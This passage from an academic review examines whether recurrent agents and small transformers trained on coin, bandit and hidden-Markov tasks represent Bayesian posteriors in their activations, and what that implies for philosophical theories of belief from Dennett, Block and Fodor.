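The reservoir effect reappeared on the two-armed bandit, where φ recovered the belief with low error from the recurrent layers of untrained networks. In an appendix, Kuo and colleagues explain that such a network may store a "verbose representation of the history", from which a sufficiently expressive function can compute the Bayesian state. They conclude that decoding, a common method that trains a function to read a quantity out of a network's activations, can't establish equivalence by itself. They call two agents equivalent only if the state and output errors are low in both directions.

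This standard is sensible because, as the table shows, decoding alone would make the reward-only agent look as Bayesian as the predictive agent on the Tiger tasks. But the reviewer's objection to the 2020 experiments still applies, because φ is still a neural network with three hidden layers and its power is never varied. Repeating the fit with simpler functions, down to a linear one, would show how much of the belief is readily available in each layer and how much φ has to compute. Fitting φ to the raw history as well would show how much of the computation the network has already done, though in the Tiger problem, as with coins, that amount could only be small.

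### Finding information and using it

The oracle bandit is the clearest case in which the two agents differ in performance. The optimal agent pulls the oracle first and then the winning arm five times, for an average undiscounted total reward of 25.55. Trying ordinary arms one by one until the winner turns up yields 14.4. The difficulty is that the optimal first pull looks like a mistake, since the average reward is 0.55 for the oracle and 1.4 for an untried ordinary arm.

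The predictive agent learned the optimal policy. The reward-only agent learned to start with the oracle but did not consistently pull the arm that the oracle identified. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to inadequate representation learning, and the agent's bottleneck does hold little usable information about the winning arm. Mapping the reward-only agent's states to Bayesian belief states gives an error of 0.0645, compared with 0.0008 for the predictive agent.

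In the recurrent layer, however, the reward-only agent's error is only about 0.005, so in most runs φ could accurately recover the oracle's answer from that layer. The agent apparently had information about which arm wins in its memory but failed to use it when choosing. Whether the agent seems to lack this information or to have it but be unable to use it therefore depends on which layer one examines. The recurrent layer's decoding error alone would have suggested that the agent was nearly Bayesian, although it was making the wrong choices.

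### Does a more Bayesian state generalize better?

Kuo and colleagues tested whether the predictive agent also performs better on new tasks. They trained both agents on the moving tiger with a listening accuracy of 0.7 and then, without further training, tested them at an accuracy of 0.8. The predictive agent averaged a return of −15.94 and the reward-only agent −25.56. They also trained agents on oracle bandits in which the winner was always one of arms 1 to 5, then continued training with winners among arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new version faster.

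They suggest that the predictive agent generalizes better because its representation is better. But only the predictive agent came near the optimal return on the task both agents had trained on, the moving tiger with an accuracy of 0.7. An agent that plays badly at 0.7 can be expected to play badly at 0.8 too, whatever its states are like. A fair test would compare agents with equal returns on the training task.

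Kuo and colleagues describe the predictive agent's return of −15.94 as near-optimal, but it doesn't show how much the agent relied on its belief about the tiger's position. An agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would get about −15.7 in an episode of 30 steps and −17.4 in one of 40, the lengths used in the experiment. The reward-only agent's return is lower than listening at every step would give, so that agent must have lost reward by opening doors.

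It is also not obvious that an accurate Bayesian belief should transfer here. An agent with a fixed belief that listening is right 70 percent of the time would keep updating at that rate when the accuracy rose to 0.8. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is at least 91 percent sure where the treasure is. With a stationary tiger, that requires two matching sounds at an accuracy of 0.8 but three at 0.7, so the agent would listen longer than necessary. This would reduce its reward only slightly because the penalty for listening is small. The test at 0.8 is therefore mild, since a fall in accuracy would reduce the agent's reward much more.

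The better generalization is hard to attribute to the representation, mainly because the agents also differ in how they learn. The predictive agent's memory learns from every observation and reward, while the reward-only agent's memory learns only from a noisy signal about which actions led to reward. The predictive agent's policy layers also learn separately from its memory. Either difference could improve generalization even if closeness to Bayesian beliefs played no part. The training objective might also help by producing a better memory, but we can't tell how much each contributes from an experiment that changes both at once.

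The variants without the penalty or with the reward signal added share most of the predictive training but differ in how close their states are to the Bayesian ones. If the closer variants also generalized better, the representation would be a more likely cause of the better generalization. Kuo and colleagues report state comparisons for these variants but give generalization results only for the two main agents. Training the action layers of the reward-only design on the exact Bayesian belief would be another test, since it would give them the ideal representation without any predictive training.

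## Posteriors in the activations of transformers

The recurrent agents in Mikulik et al. and Kuo et al. compress everything they retain into a fixed-size memory, which we can compare directly with a Bayesian state. A transformer has no such memory, so we have to decide what counts as its state before we can make the same comparison.

### A state that grows with every input

A transformer's input is a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and single symbols in small experiments. For each token the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to in two stages. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. It computes a key for each token, which determines how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. A small feedforward network, usually called the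 MLP, then transforms each token's list separately.

The only past information the network needs to process the next token is the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer. These keys and values are therefore its state, and the transition function adds a set for each new token. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) uses this fact to define transformers as recurrent networks whose state grows without limit.

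A transformer that caches its keys and values resembles the recorder, the coin predictor that stores every toss, because it never overwrites an entry. One can normally work out each token from its first-layer key and value, and so compute the Bayesian state from the transformer's state, even if the weights are random. The Bayesian state doesn't determine the transformer's state, because heads-tails and tails-heads give the same Bayesian state but different keys and values in any transformer that receives positions. The definition of computational equivalence therefore gives the same answer for nearly every transformer, whatever its training.

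A more informative question is whether the network computes a posterior in its activations (the numbers in the residual stream as it runs), and at which layer.

A transformer that computes posteriors can't keep computing each one from the last, as a Bayesian state machine does, because attention in one layer reads only what lower layers have computed for earlier tokens. Ten updates that each depend on the previous one would take at least ten layers. An experiment can therefore test the network's outputs, its states at each position, or the update between positions, and the network may pass one test without passing the others.

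### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, made the comparison of states that later studies build on. They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and influences which symbol appears. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states, each paired with one of the symbols A, B and C. At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The resulting state then produces its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

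An observer who knows these numbers starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. After an A, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, they become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Order matters here, unlike with coins, since B followed by A gives 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. If we plot each set of three probabilities as a point in a triangle, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

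Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol from inputs of up to ten symbols. They fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the residual stream after the last layer to the three exact probabilities. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The result held when they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest, and it disappeared when they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs.

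This is better evidence than the recurrent studies offer, because a linear map can do much less of the inference than a neural network with three hidden layers. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it isn't the reservoir effect found in untrained recurrent networks. In Mess3, however, the next-symbol probabilities already determine the belief. The probability that A comes next is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the current probability of A's state. Any network that predicts well must therefore output the equivalent of the belief, and the regression mostly shows that the activations also encode the belief linearly.

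In a second task, each sequence repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts can pass through 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The regression recovered these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs agreed closely with distances between the exact ones (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) and much less with distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). The network therefore keeps distinctions that don't affect its next prediction. However, the regression used at least 256 numbers as input, and only 2,046 strings of up to ten bits exist, so a good fit by chance was more likely. The reported shuffling and held-out checks are for Mess3.

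Shai and colleagues tested whether activations represent belief states, and they note that they did not test how the network updates those states. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the cycle task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A transformer can therefore produce optimal outputs without a linear representation, although training did produce one.

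### Tasks with an exact answer key

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built tasks with known posteriors and far too many hidden possibilities to memorize. In one task, each sequence has a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network receives the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for an input that has not appeared. The exact prediction gives equal probability to every output that has not appeared, so after 16 pairs each of the remaining four gets 1/4, which is an entropy of 2 bits. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, whose probabilities are encoded at the start of the input.

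A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the exact entropy on 2,000 new pairings with an average error of 0.003 bits. On the hidden Markov models, a nine-layer transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an error of 0.000075 bits over the 20 steps used in training, 0.0125 bits over 30 steps and 0.029 bits over 50 steps. The KL divergences between the full distributions were also very small at the training length. A feedforward network of similar size, which received the whole sequence as one flat input, had errors of 1.85 bits on the pairings and about 0.4 bits on the hidden Markov models.

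The outputs match very closely in these results, and Agarwal and colleagues say their claim is about the input-output function. The precision of the match depends on the training run or the exact design. A second transformer of about the same size, which they trained for a comparison of architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov models, about 650 times the first transformer's. An LSTM did as well as the transformers on the pairings but failed on the hidden Markov models, with an error of 0.41 bits.

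Their evidence about states is weaker. In the pairing network, attention outputs late in training lie along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior. But entropy measures only how uncertain a belief is. A belief that puts 90 percent on the first hidden state can have the same entropy as one that puts 90 percent on the second, so the activations could be ordered by entropy without encoding which state the network favors.

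They also removed parts of the networks. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold. A version without attention in its top two layers did fairly well over 20 steps but had an error of 1.79 bits over 50 steps. The networks therefore depend on these parts, but the results don't show whether the parts represent a posterior.

### Mixing weights and the exact posterior

A more specific test compares numbers in the activations with the posterior probabilities of particular tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) runs this test on biased dice, linear regressions and Markov chains, with three training tasks of each kind. The networks had 6 layers, or 16 for regression.

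They first computed a task vector for each task by running the network on long sequences from that task, averaging its activations, and subtracting the average over all tasks. Early in a sequence, when the task is still uncertain, the activations of a Bayesian network of this type should be a mix of the three vectors, weighted by the posterior probabilities. In the earlier example with coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, one head should put the activations four fifths of the way from the first coin's vector to the second's.

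Mixtures of the task vectors, plus a term for the latest token, explained nearly all the variation in the activations at most layers and positions. The main exceptions were early positions and late layers, and the share of variation explained fell to 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two layers of the Markov network. The fitted weights closely tracked the exact posterior as evidence accumulated. The states therefore match at each position, and the match covers the whole posterior over the three tasks.

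Yan and colleagues then replaced the network's mixing weights with random ones and compared its outputs with the predictions that the random weights imply. The replacement reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Attaching the vectors to the wrong tasks did not reduce the divergence. The network therefore uses the mixture when it predicts.

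The network's state contains more than the mixture. After ten heads, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is already above 0.999999, and after twelve it is slightly closer to 1. No realistic measurement of the mixing weights could distinguish the two cases. But ten tails would then lower the first probability to 1/2 and the second only to 16/17. A noisy memory that held only the weights would lose this difference, whereas a transformer can still use attention to read the earlier tosses.

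### How attention and later steps build the belief

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer computes the Mess3 beliefs when it can't update them one at a time. After the attention stage, the activations already formed a fractal, but a different one from the exact beliefs. They explain it with a formula in which every earlier symbol makes its own separate correction:

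Pr(S_d) + Σ_s [Pr(S_d | z_s) − Pr(S_d)], summed over s from 1 to d

Here S_d is the hidden state at step d and z_s is the symbol at step s. Each bracket is the change that one symbol would make to the probabilities if it were the only one observed.

In one of their settings, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and produces its own symbol with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the formula gives the three states 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13, while Bayes' rule gives 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. The gap widens when a symbol repeats. After a long run of As, the formula gives A's state 0.93 instead of 0.82, because it counts each new A in full even though the earlier ones already made that state likely.

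The formula also predicts how much attention the network should give each earlier symbol. In this setting, the weight should be multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, whatever the symbols are, and the trained weights closely matched this. If the hidden state is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay, the influence of a symbol should alternate between positive and negative with distance. A single attention head (one set of keys, values and weights) can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, a transformer with one head did worse on such data, and adding a second head solved the problem. The formula fits less well when symbols identify their states very reliably.

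The MLP then transforms the intermediate pattern to closely match the exact Bayesian beliefs. The network computes its final states by adding up separate corrections from all the symbols and adjusting the total, rather than by updating the previous belief.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, found a comparable division of labor in 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. Each group of three symbols in their data represents a binary cause and two effects, in random order. Each effect has the same value as the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the symbols come from. When the effects come first, the network has to infer the cause from them. The table gives the exact posterior when this probability is 0.8, and the activations' value along the direction that Mohammadpour and Franke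 identify as the belief.

| Effects observed | Exact probability that the cause is positive | Belief direction after attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Neutral |
| One positive | 0.8 | Positive |
| Two positive | 0.94 | Positive, by the same amount |
| One positive, one negative | 0.5 | Neutral |

Attention roughly averages the two effects, so attention alone would not strengthen the belief after a second positive effect. Most of the strengthening comes from the final LayerNorm, which rescales the activations to a standard size. The activations are smaller after two effects than after one, so LayerNorm enlarges them more. This procedure can give the exact answer because multiplying an average by a count gives a sum, and Bayes' rule also sums evidence in log odds.

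The counting was less accurate for combinations missing from training. For one alphabet, each network was never trained to predict the cause after both effects. The networks still inferred the right direction, but two agreeing effects gave less than twice the log odds of one. Mohammadpour and Franke attribute the shortfall to several small misalignments between components of the network.

They also shifted the activations along the belief direction, and the network's predictions for the cause and the unseen effect changed together, in about the proportion Bayes' rule requires. For example, if the cause is positive with probability 0.8, the unseen effect should be positive with probability 0.68. This is a harder test than changing one prediction, because an activation that only raised the probability of one answer would not produce the right change in the other. The study covers outputs, states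 and the step from one effect to two, but two effects are too few to tell us much about repeated updating.

### Exact inference or a shortcut?

Agarwal and colleagues say that transformers can perform exact Bayesian inference. They take the smooth growth of the error beyond the training length as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works at any position. Piotrowski and colleagues argue that the architecture impedes recursion, so the network approximates Bayes' rule in parallel.

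Piotrowski and colleagues have the better argument about recursion. Nine layers can't run 50 updates one after another, and a parallel approximation could also deteriorate smoothly. The nine-layer network's error was about 380 times as large over 50 steps as over 20. This is hard to reconcile with an exact algorithm, although the error remained small in absolute terms.

The two studies used different tasks, however. Piotrowski and colleagues trained each network on one hidden Markov model, so training could build that model's rate of decay into the attention weights. Agarwal and colleagues gave their networks a new model in each sequence, so the networks have to use the probabilities given in the input. Fixed weights and fixed corrections can't explain their success. To find out what does, one could look for the exact beliefs in the nine-layer network's activations, as Shai and colleagues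 did in their network, and then change them.

The pairing task barely distinguishes inference from a shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues stress that there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings, which is too many to memorize. But a network only needs to track which outputs have been used and give the rest equal probability. This rule gives the exact Bayesian prediction without representing any pairing. It would give wrong predictions if some pairings were more common than others, while a Bayesian agent with the right prior would not, so training on an uneven mixture of pairings would be more informative.

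Yan and colleagues find two methods in one network. They trained on three main tasks, which made up 90 percent of the data, and many minor ones. With enough minor tasks, the network also handled new tasks, using directions in its activations nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. They measured the drop in performance from removing each set of directions as a percentage of what the network normally gains from the context. When they removed the task-vector directions, the drop was 84 to 211 percent on the main tasks and at most 13 percent on new ones. When they removed the other directions, it was 85 to nearly 100 percent on new tasks and at most 4 percent on the main tasks.

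They reserve the word "Bayesian" for the method based on task vectors. But the directions used for new tasks encode running statistics, such as how often each face of the die has come up. Under a broad prior over dice, these frequencies and the number of rolls are sufficient to compute the posterior. Whether the second method is Bayesian therefore depends on the choice of prior, as it does for the outputs studied by Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues. The activations show that one network can contain both methods at the same time.

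In a bracket task used by Yan and colleagues, a network reads a balanced string of 20 brackets scattered among random symbols. If all balanced strings are equally likely, the probabilities of the future brackets depend only on how many have appeared and how many are still open. The network's loss was nearly Bayes-optimal, but its activations encoded the whole sequence of brackets so far, much more than it needed for prediction. The number of open brackets left 58 to 84 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained, while the full sequence left about 3 percent.

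### What carries over to large language models

The small networks show that transformers can represent posteriors in a simple form and can learn to do so through ordinary training. They had between about 4,000 and 3 million parameters, and most were trained on a single kind of artificial source until they predicted it almost perfectly. Language models have billions of parameters and far more varied training data. Shai and colleagues add that the beliefs needed for realistic text would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could hold them only in compressed form. It is unknown which parts of those beliefs the model would keep.

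In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for the same patterns in openly available language models. One test gave the models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. They computed a reference posterior from a uniform prior and an assumed reliability for the labels. On average, the models' entropy differed from the reference by between 0.23 bits (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.59 bits (DeepSeek-V2-Lite), compared with 0.003 or less for the best small networks. In four of the five models, the main direction of variation in the last layer tracked the reference entropy, with correlations of about 0.65 to 0.8. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses a compressed form of attention, the correlation was 0.03.

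The comparison is difficult to interpret because Agarwal and colleagues describe the reference as the entropy of the posterior over a hidden probability, while the model's figure is the entropy of its next prediction. The two can change differently. For example, many tosses of a fair coin narrow the posterior but leave the next toss just as uncertain. Some measurements also conflict. For Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, the researchers report that the main direction accounts for 80 percent of the variation in one analysis and 12 to 25 percent in another.

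They also removed the direction that tracked uncertainty from Pythia-410M. This destroyed the pattern in the activations, but the model's answers did not become correspondingly less Bayesian. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, or its answers may not depend on it. In the small networks of Yan and colleagues and of Mohammadpour and Franke, by contrast, the predictions changed in line with the altered activations.

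Yan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts made up of statements by one of three invented personas. They built a vector for each persona and measured their mixing weights in the model's sixth layer. Each weight was 1/3 with no statements, and the correct persona's weight rose to 0.95 after 128 statements. A posterior would also rise, but the increase may be too small. If the statements were independent, an exact posterior of 0.95 would mean that the average statement was only about 3 percent more likely under the correct persona than under the others, which seems too little for statements written to express a persona.

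Yan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative because nobody can compute the exact posterior. They have not yet changed the weights in the language model to see whether its answers shift accordingly, a test that their small networks passed.

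## Which equivalence supports the claim that a network holds beliefs?

The experiments on recurrent agents and transformers suggest an argument that some trained networks hold beliefs:

1. The network's states map onto posteriors, and the map preserves transitions and outputs.
2. A system whose states map onto posteriors in this way implements Bayesian inference.
3. The states of a system that implements Bayesian inference are beliefs about the hidden parameter.

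If the argument works, a network trained on coin flips can believe that the coin it is observing favors heads. Experiments can test the first premise. The second depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, and the third on what it takes to believe something. Some philosophers would do without the first two premises, because they think anything that behaves in the right ways has beliefs.

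### Two senses of "computational"

Mikulik and colleagues say they compare agents "at their computational level", citing the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what function a system computes and why that function suits its purpose. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

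All coin predictors that follow the counting rule, including the lookup table, are the same at Marr's computational level. Simulation compares states and transitions, which belong to his algorithmic level. "Computationally equivalent" in the 2020 paper is therefore a stronger claim than "equivalent at Marr's computational level", which requires only the same outputs.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted an even stricter comparison. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same functional architecture, the fixed set of basic operations available to them. Two-way simulation falls between weak and strong equivalence. A counter that adds one to a count and a counter that looks up its next state in a table simulate each other but use different algorithms.

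Pylyshyn's evidence for strong equivalence included how a person's response time grows with the difficulty of a problem. Response time can't provide such evidence for a recurrent network, which performs the same number of operations on every toss. The closest substitute is to examine the network's internal computations, for example by finding the layer where a posterior first appears. The one-layer transformers of Piotrowski and colleagues failed this kind of comparison because they added up separate corrections instead of updating the previous belief. This is only weak evidence against the claim that they hold beliefs, because we don't expect two people who share a belief to have reached it by the same steps.

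### A map that runs one way

Mikulik and colleagues conclude that they confirmed computational equivalence, but their measurements support it in only one direction, with a map from the network's states to the Bayes-optimal agent's states. On the prediction tasks, matching outputs already imply that such a map exists. On the bandit tasks, matching outputs don't imply this, but untrained networks often had state errors about as low as trained ones.

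If the first premise requires maps in both directions between network and posterior, few of the trained networks satisfy it. The best candidates are the narrow bottleneck layers of the predictive agents that Kuo and colleagues trained, though those layers are only part of each network's memory. If a map from network to posterior is enough, almost any network that predicts well satisfies the premise, and so does the lookup table. The case for belief then depends on the other two premises.

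### When a map amounts to an implementation

A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states over a minute. Someone could match these states, in order, to the states in a run of any computer program, so that every transition in the run had a counterpart in the rock. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments of this kind to show that merely labeling states is not enough to implement a computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the physical system must correspond to parts of the computational state, and that the causal relations among them must match. A rock does not meet this condition because its changes would not follow the program if the program's input had been different.

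*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes Chalmers's condition precise. One first recodes the system's variables with an invertible function, then groups them so that each group stands for one variable of the computation. The system implements the computation if changing a group has the same effects as changing the variable it stands for. Whether a system implements a computation then depends on which recodings one allows.

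Suppose a network has seen heads-tails-heads and predicts heads next with probability 3/5. We replace only the part of its memory that seems to encode the counts (2,1) with the same part from a run with one head and four tails. If the network implements the counter, it should now predict heads with probability 2/7, and with probability 3/8 after another head. Replacing the whole memory would show nothing, because it would put the network in the same state as the other run.

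A recorder passes this test if we are allowed to recode its memory in any way. We can rewrite any sequence as its counts and a number that identifies its order. Heads-tails-heads, for example, is the second of the three ways to arrange two heads and a tail. If we keep "second" and change the counts to one head and four tails, we get tails-heads-tails-tails-tails, and the recorder predicts heads with probability 2/7. But the counts come from our recoding, so passing the test shows little about the recorder.

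Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem is general. Given five assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task as a network, some invertible recoding makes the network pass such swapping tests. The most important assumption is that no layer loses any information about the input, so that every layer is in effect a recorder. They show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this assumption, ignoring rounding. In their experiments, a language model had to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible recoding, even models with random weights, which could not do the task, matched the proposed algorithm on 100 percent of the swaps. The recodings failed on names absent from the fitting data, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of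 overfitting. With linear recodings, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

One response is to allow only simple recodings. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (sameness or difference). Rotating the activations of one layer was enough to reveal the steps that psychologists had proposed for the task. Researchers often favor linear maps because later parts of a network, or of a brain, can easily use information that is linearly available. But this is a rule of thumb, and Geiger and colleagues also cite small recurrent networks that stored sequences of symbols in a form no linear map can read.

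Even a linear test can't always distinguish a counter from a recorder, because summing stored tosses is linear. The best support for the second premise comes from networks such as those of Yan and colleagues. When the researchers changed the posterior-like mixture of task vectors in the activations, the networks' predictions moved in the expected direction.

### The same dispute about people

Cognitive scientists have built Bayesian models of human perception for decades, and philosophers disagree about what the success of these models shows. Michael Rescorla defends realism. He argues that if a Bayesian model explains someone's perception well, we have reason to think that the person really has something like the probabilities in the model, and that these probabilities change roughly as the model describes. He leaves the question of how the brain realizes them to neuroscience.

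Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès recommend a more cautious, instrumentalist view, on which Bayesian models are useful tools for predicting and organizing data about performance. They use Marr's levels to argue that a model's success at the computational level doesn't show that the brain runs a Bayesian algorithm. They would be more inclined to accept that the brain is Bayesian if the models also made successful predictions about neural mechanisms.

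Researchers are in a better position with artificial networks because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, they can record and change almost anything in them. Piotrowski and colleagues correctly predicted how a trained network would spread its attention, which is the kind of prediction Colombo and Seriès ask for. The result supports a moderate realism about the beliefs in that network's final states, but not the view that the network reaches them by applying Bayes' rule.

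### What the states are about

Suppose a network does implement the coin counter. Its state after heads-tails-heads could represent at least three things: the counts so far (two heads and one tail), a 3/5 probability that the next toss lands heads, or a Beta(3,2) distribution over the coin's bias. Only the last is a belief about the hidden parameter, so defending the third premise requires a reason to prefer that interpretation.

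Geiger and colleagues say that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. The first two criteria don't help much in deciding which property the counter's state represents, because the state carries information about the past tosses, the coming toss and the bias, and the counter's predictions depend on that information.

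The possibility of error is more useful. If a coin with a bias of 0.2 lands heads three times in a row, the counter's state is (3,0). This state is a correct record of the flips but a very inaccurate estimate of the bias, since the posterior mean is 0.8. If a network miscounts the same flips and ends up in the state for (2,1), the record itself is wrong.

Suppose a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads happens to land heads three times, so the network's estimate of its bias is too high. Training doesn't discourage this error, because no predictor can avoid such estimates without doing worse on average. It does discourage miscounts, which raise the average loss. This suggests that the network's states represent the counts. But further tosses in the episode pull the estimate toward 0.2, while nothing restores a head that the network failed to count. This suggests that the states represent the bias.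 Both descriptions make sense, and the criteria don't favor either one.

There is also a more general difficulty, which is that whether a system makes an error can depend on how we describe it. A leaky counter, which gives recent tosses more weight, misrepresents the number of heads after a long sequence. But it always correctly represents a weighted tally of recent tosses, and one could say that this is what it computes. Geiger and colleagues conclude that accounting for misrepresentation may require us to prefer a simpler description over one that fits the system exactly. They suggest that a system's tendency to correct certain responses could justify this preference. Training plays a similar role for meta-trained networks. The Bayesian predictor minimizes the training loss, so training pulls the network toward it, and it makes sense to treat departures from it as errors.

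The counter's state has to fix the predictions for every possible future, and those predictions together determine the posterior. So even if the states stand only for predictions, that is a weaker objection to the claim that the network holds beliefs than it seems. Bruno de Finetti went further and regarded the unknown bias as only a way of expressing opinions about tosses. On his view, it hardly matters whether the states stand for predictions or for the bias.

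Another objection is that the network can't have beliefs about coins because training rewarded it only for predicting tosses. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) answers a similar objection about language models by arguing that a training goal doesn't settle how a system achieves it. Evolution favored humans who reproduced, and humans still came to track the truth about some things. This reply answers the objection but doesn't show that any particular network tracks the coin.

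A good test would introduce a second kind of evidence. Suppose a signal sometimes indicates that the coin's bias is above one half. Given that signal, the correct probability of heads is 3/4 with no tosses and 11/16 after one head and one tail. One could train the network on episodes with tosses and episodes with the signal, but never on both together. If it then predicted about 11/16 in a mixed episode, its states would be more than a tally of tosses.

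The third premise is more plausible for some agents that act. In the Tiger problem, the agent's state determines whether it listens or opens a door, and its reward depends on where the tiger is. To explain why the agent does well, we have to mention the tiger, not just the sounds. A coin predictor's success also depends on the coin, but it can use what it has learned only to make predictions.

### Theories on which behavior is enough

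According to Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs if attributing them to it lets us predict its behavior reliably and over a wide range. We attribute the beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation, and work out what it would then do. For Dennett, we look for internal states that we can interpret as representations only after this strategy works.

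By this standard, a trained coin network does well within a very small range. Attributing beliefs to it, such as being fairly sure that the coin favors tails, predicts its output after any ordinary history. But Dennett noted that a thermostat, which can be described as believing that the room is too cold, could also control the temperature of a tank, and nothing in it makes its states about rooms. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations fit it. A network that reads strings of two symbols is close to the thermostat, since the symbols could equally be coin tosses, births or drug trial results.

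Dispositionalism about belief, which Eric Schwitzgebel defends, is a closely related view. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) quote his definition in *Against dispositionalism* and argue against it. On his view, to believe something is to match a certain stereotype, made up of dispositions, to an appropriate degree. For example, someone who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet will tend to go there to make a Manhattan and to feel disappointed on finding rye. Feelings are part of the stereotype, so a system that only behaves correctly matches only part of it.

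Schwitzgebel also allows for cases in between believing and not believing. For example, a person may read that a bridge is closed, drive toward it anyway, and remember the message only on arriving. This flexibility suits trained networks. A coin network has only one disposition from a large stereotype, giving the right predictions. A language model has many more, because it can state the odds, accept a bet and explain its reasons. But these dispositions may conflict, as when a model's continuation of a list of tosses drifts from the frequencies in the list.

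Under either theory, the argument does not need its first two premises. Both theories also treat the lookup table and the counter alike over any range of histories where the table and the counter agree.

### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) uses a lookup table to argue that behaving intelligently is not enough to be intelligent. Block asks us to imagine every conversation a person could type in an hour or less. The number is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible, and a simple machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that start with all three sentences, and so on.

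The machine responds sensibly to whatever anyone types, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. That processing doesn't have to be like ours, so Martians who behave as we do but think by other means would still be intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as searching a stored list, rule out intelligence.

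Block's argument concerns intelligence, which he takes to be the possession of thought or reason. In his view, an older objection already refutes behaviorist accounts of belief. It holds that how a person acts on a belief depends on what else the person believes and wants. Bandit agents illustrate this, because the same posterior leads to different choices when the payoffs change.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. The coin table also has a behavioral flaw because it has no entry for the twenty-first toss. Block would answer that the builder could have made the table longer. But a table of any length would still fail on longer sequences that the counting rule can handle.

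Block's argument is weaker when applied to trained networks. Somebody thought of every reply his machine gives in advance, so he can object that it only echoes that person's intelligence. This objection doesn't apply easily to a meta-trained network, because nobody worked out its predictions beforehand. Block also says that his machine's processing lacks the richness that intelligence requires, though he admits he can't say exactly what richness is. But the coin counter's processing isn't rich either. His argument gives us a reason to look inside a network, but no reason to think that finding a counter there would be enough to show that the network holds beliefs.

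Behavior can still be strong evidence about processing. Genewein and colleagues used episodes of 256 tosses, which have about 10^77 possible histories. No physical device could store a prediction for each history, so the networks that tracked the exact Bayesian predictor over 256 tosses cannot have been using a lookup table. These results don't rule out a recorder, which has to store only the tosses it has seen.

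### Beliefs as stored representations

Jerry Fodor developed the main alternative, representationalism. On this view, to believe something is to have a mental representation with that content, which plays a certain role in one's thinking. People often describe the representation as being in a "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that this metaphor was meant to convey that the same representation can take part in different attitudes, so that someone who can believe that the door is open can also hope or doubt that it is. It was never meant to describe a single place of storage.

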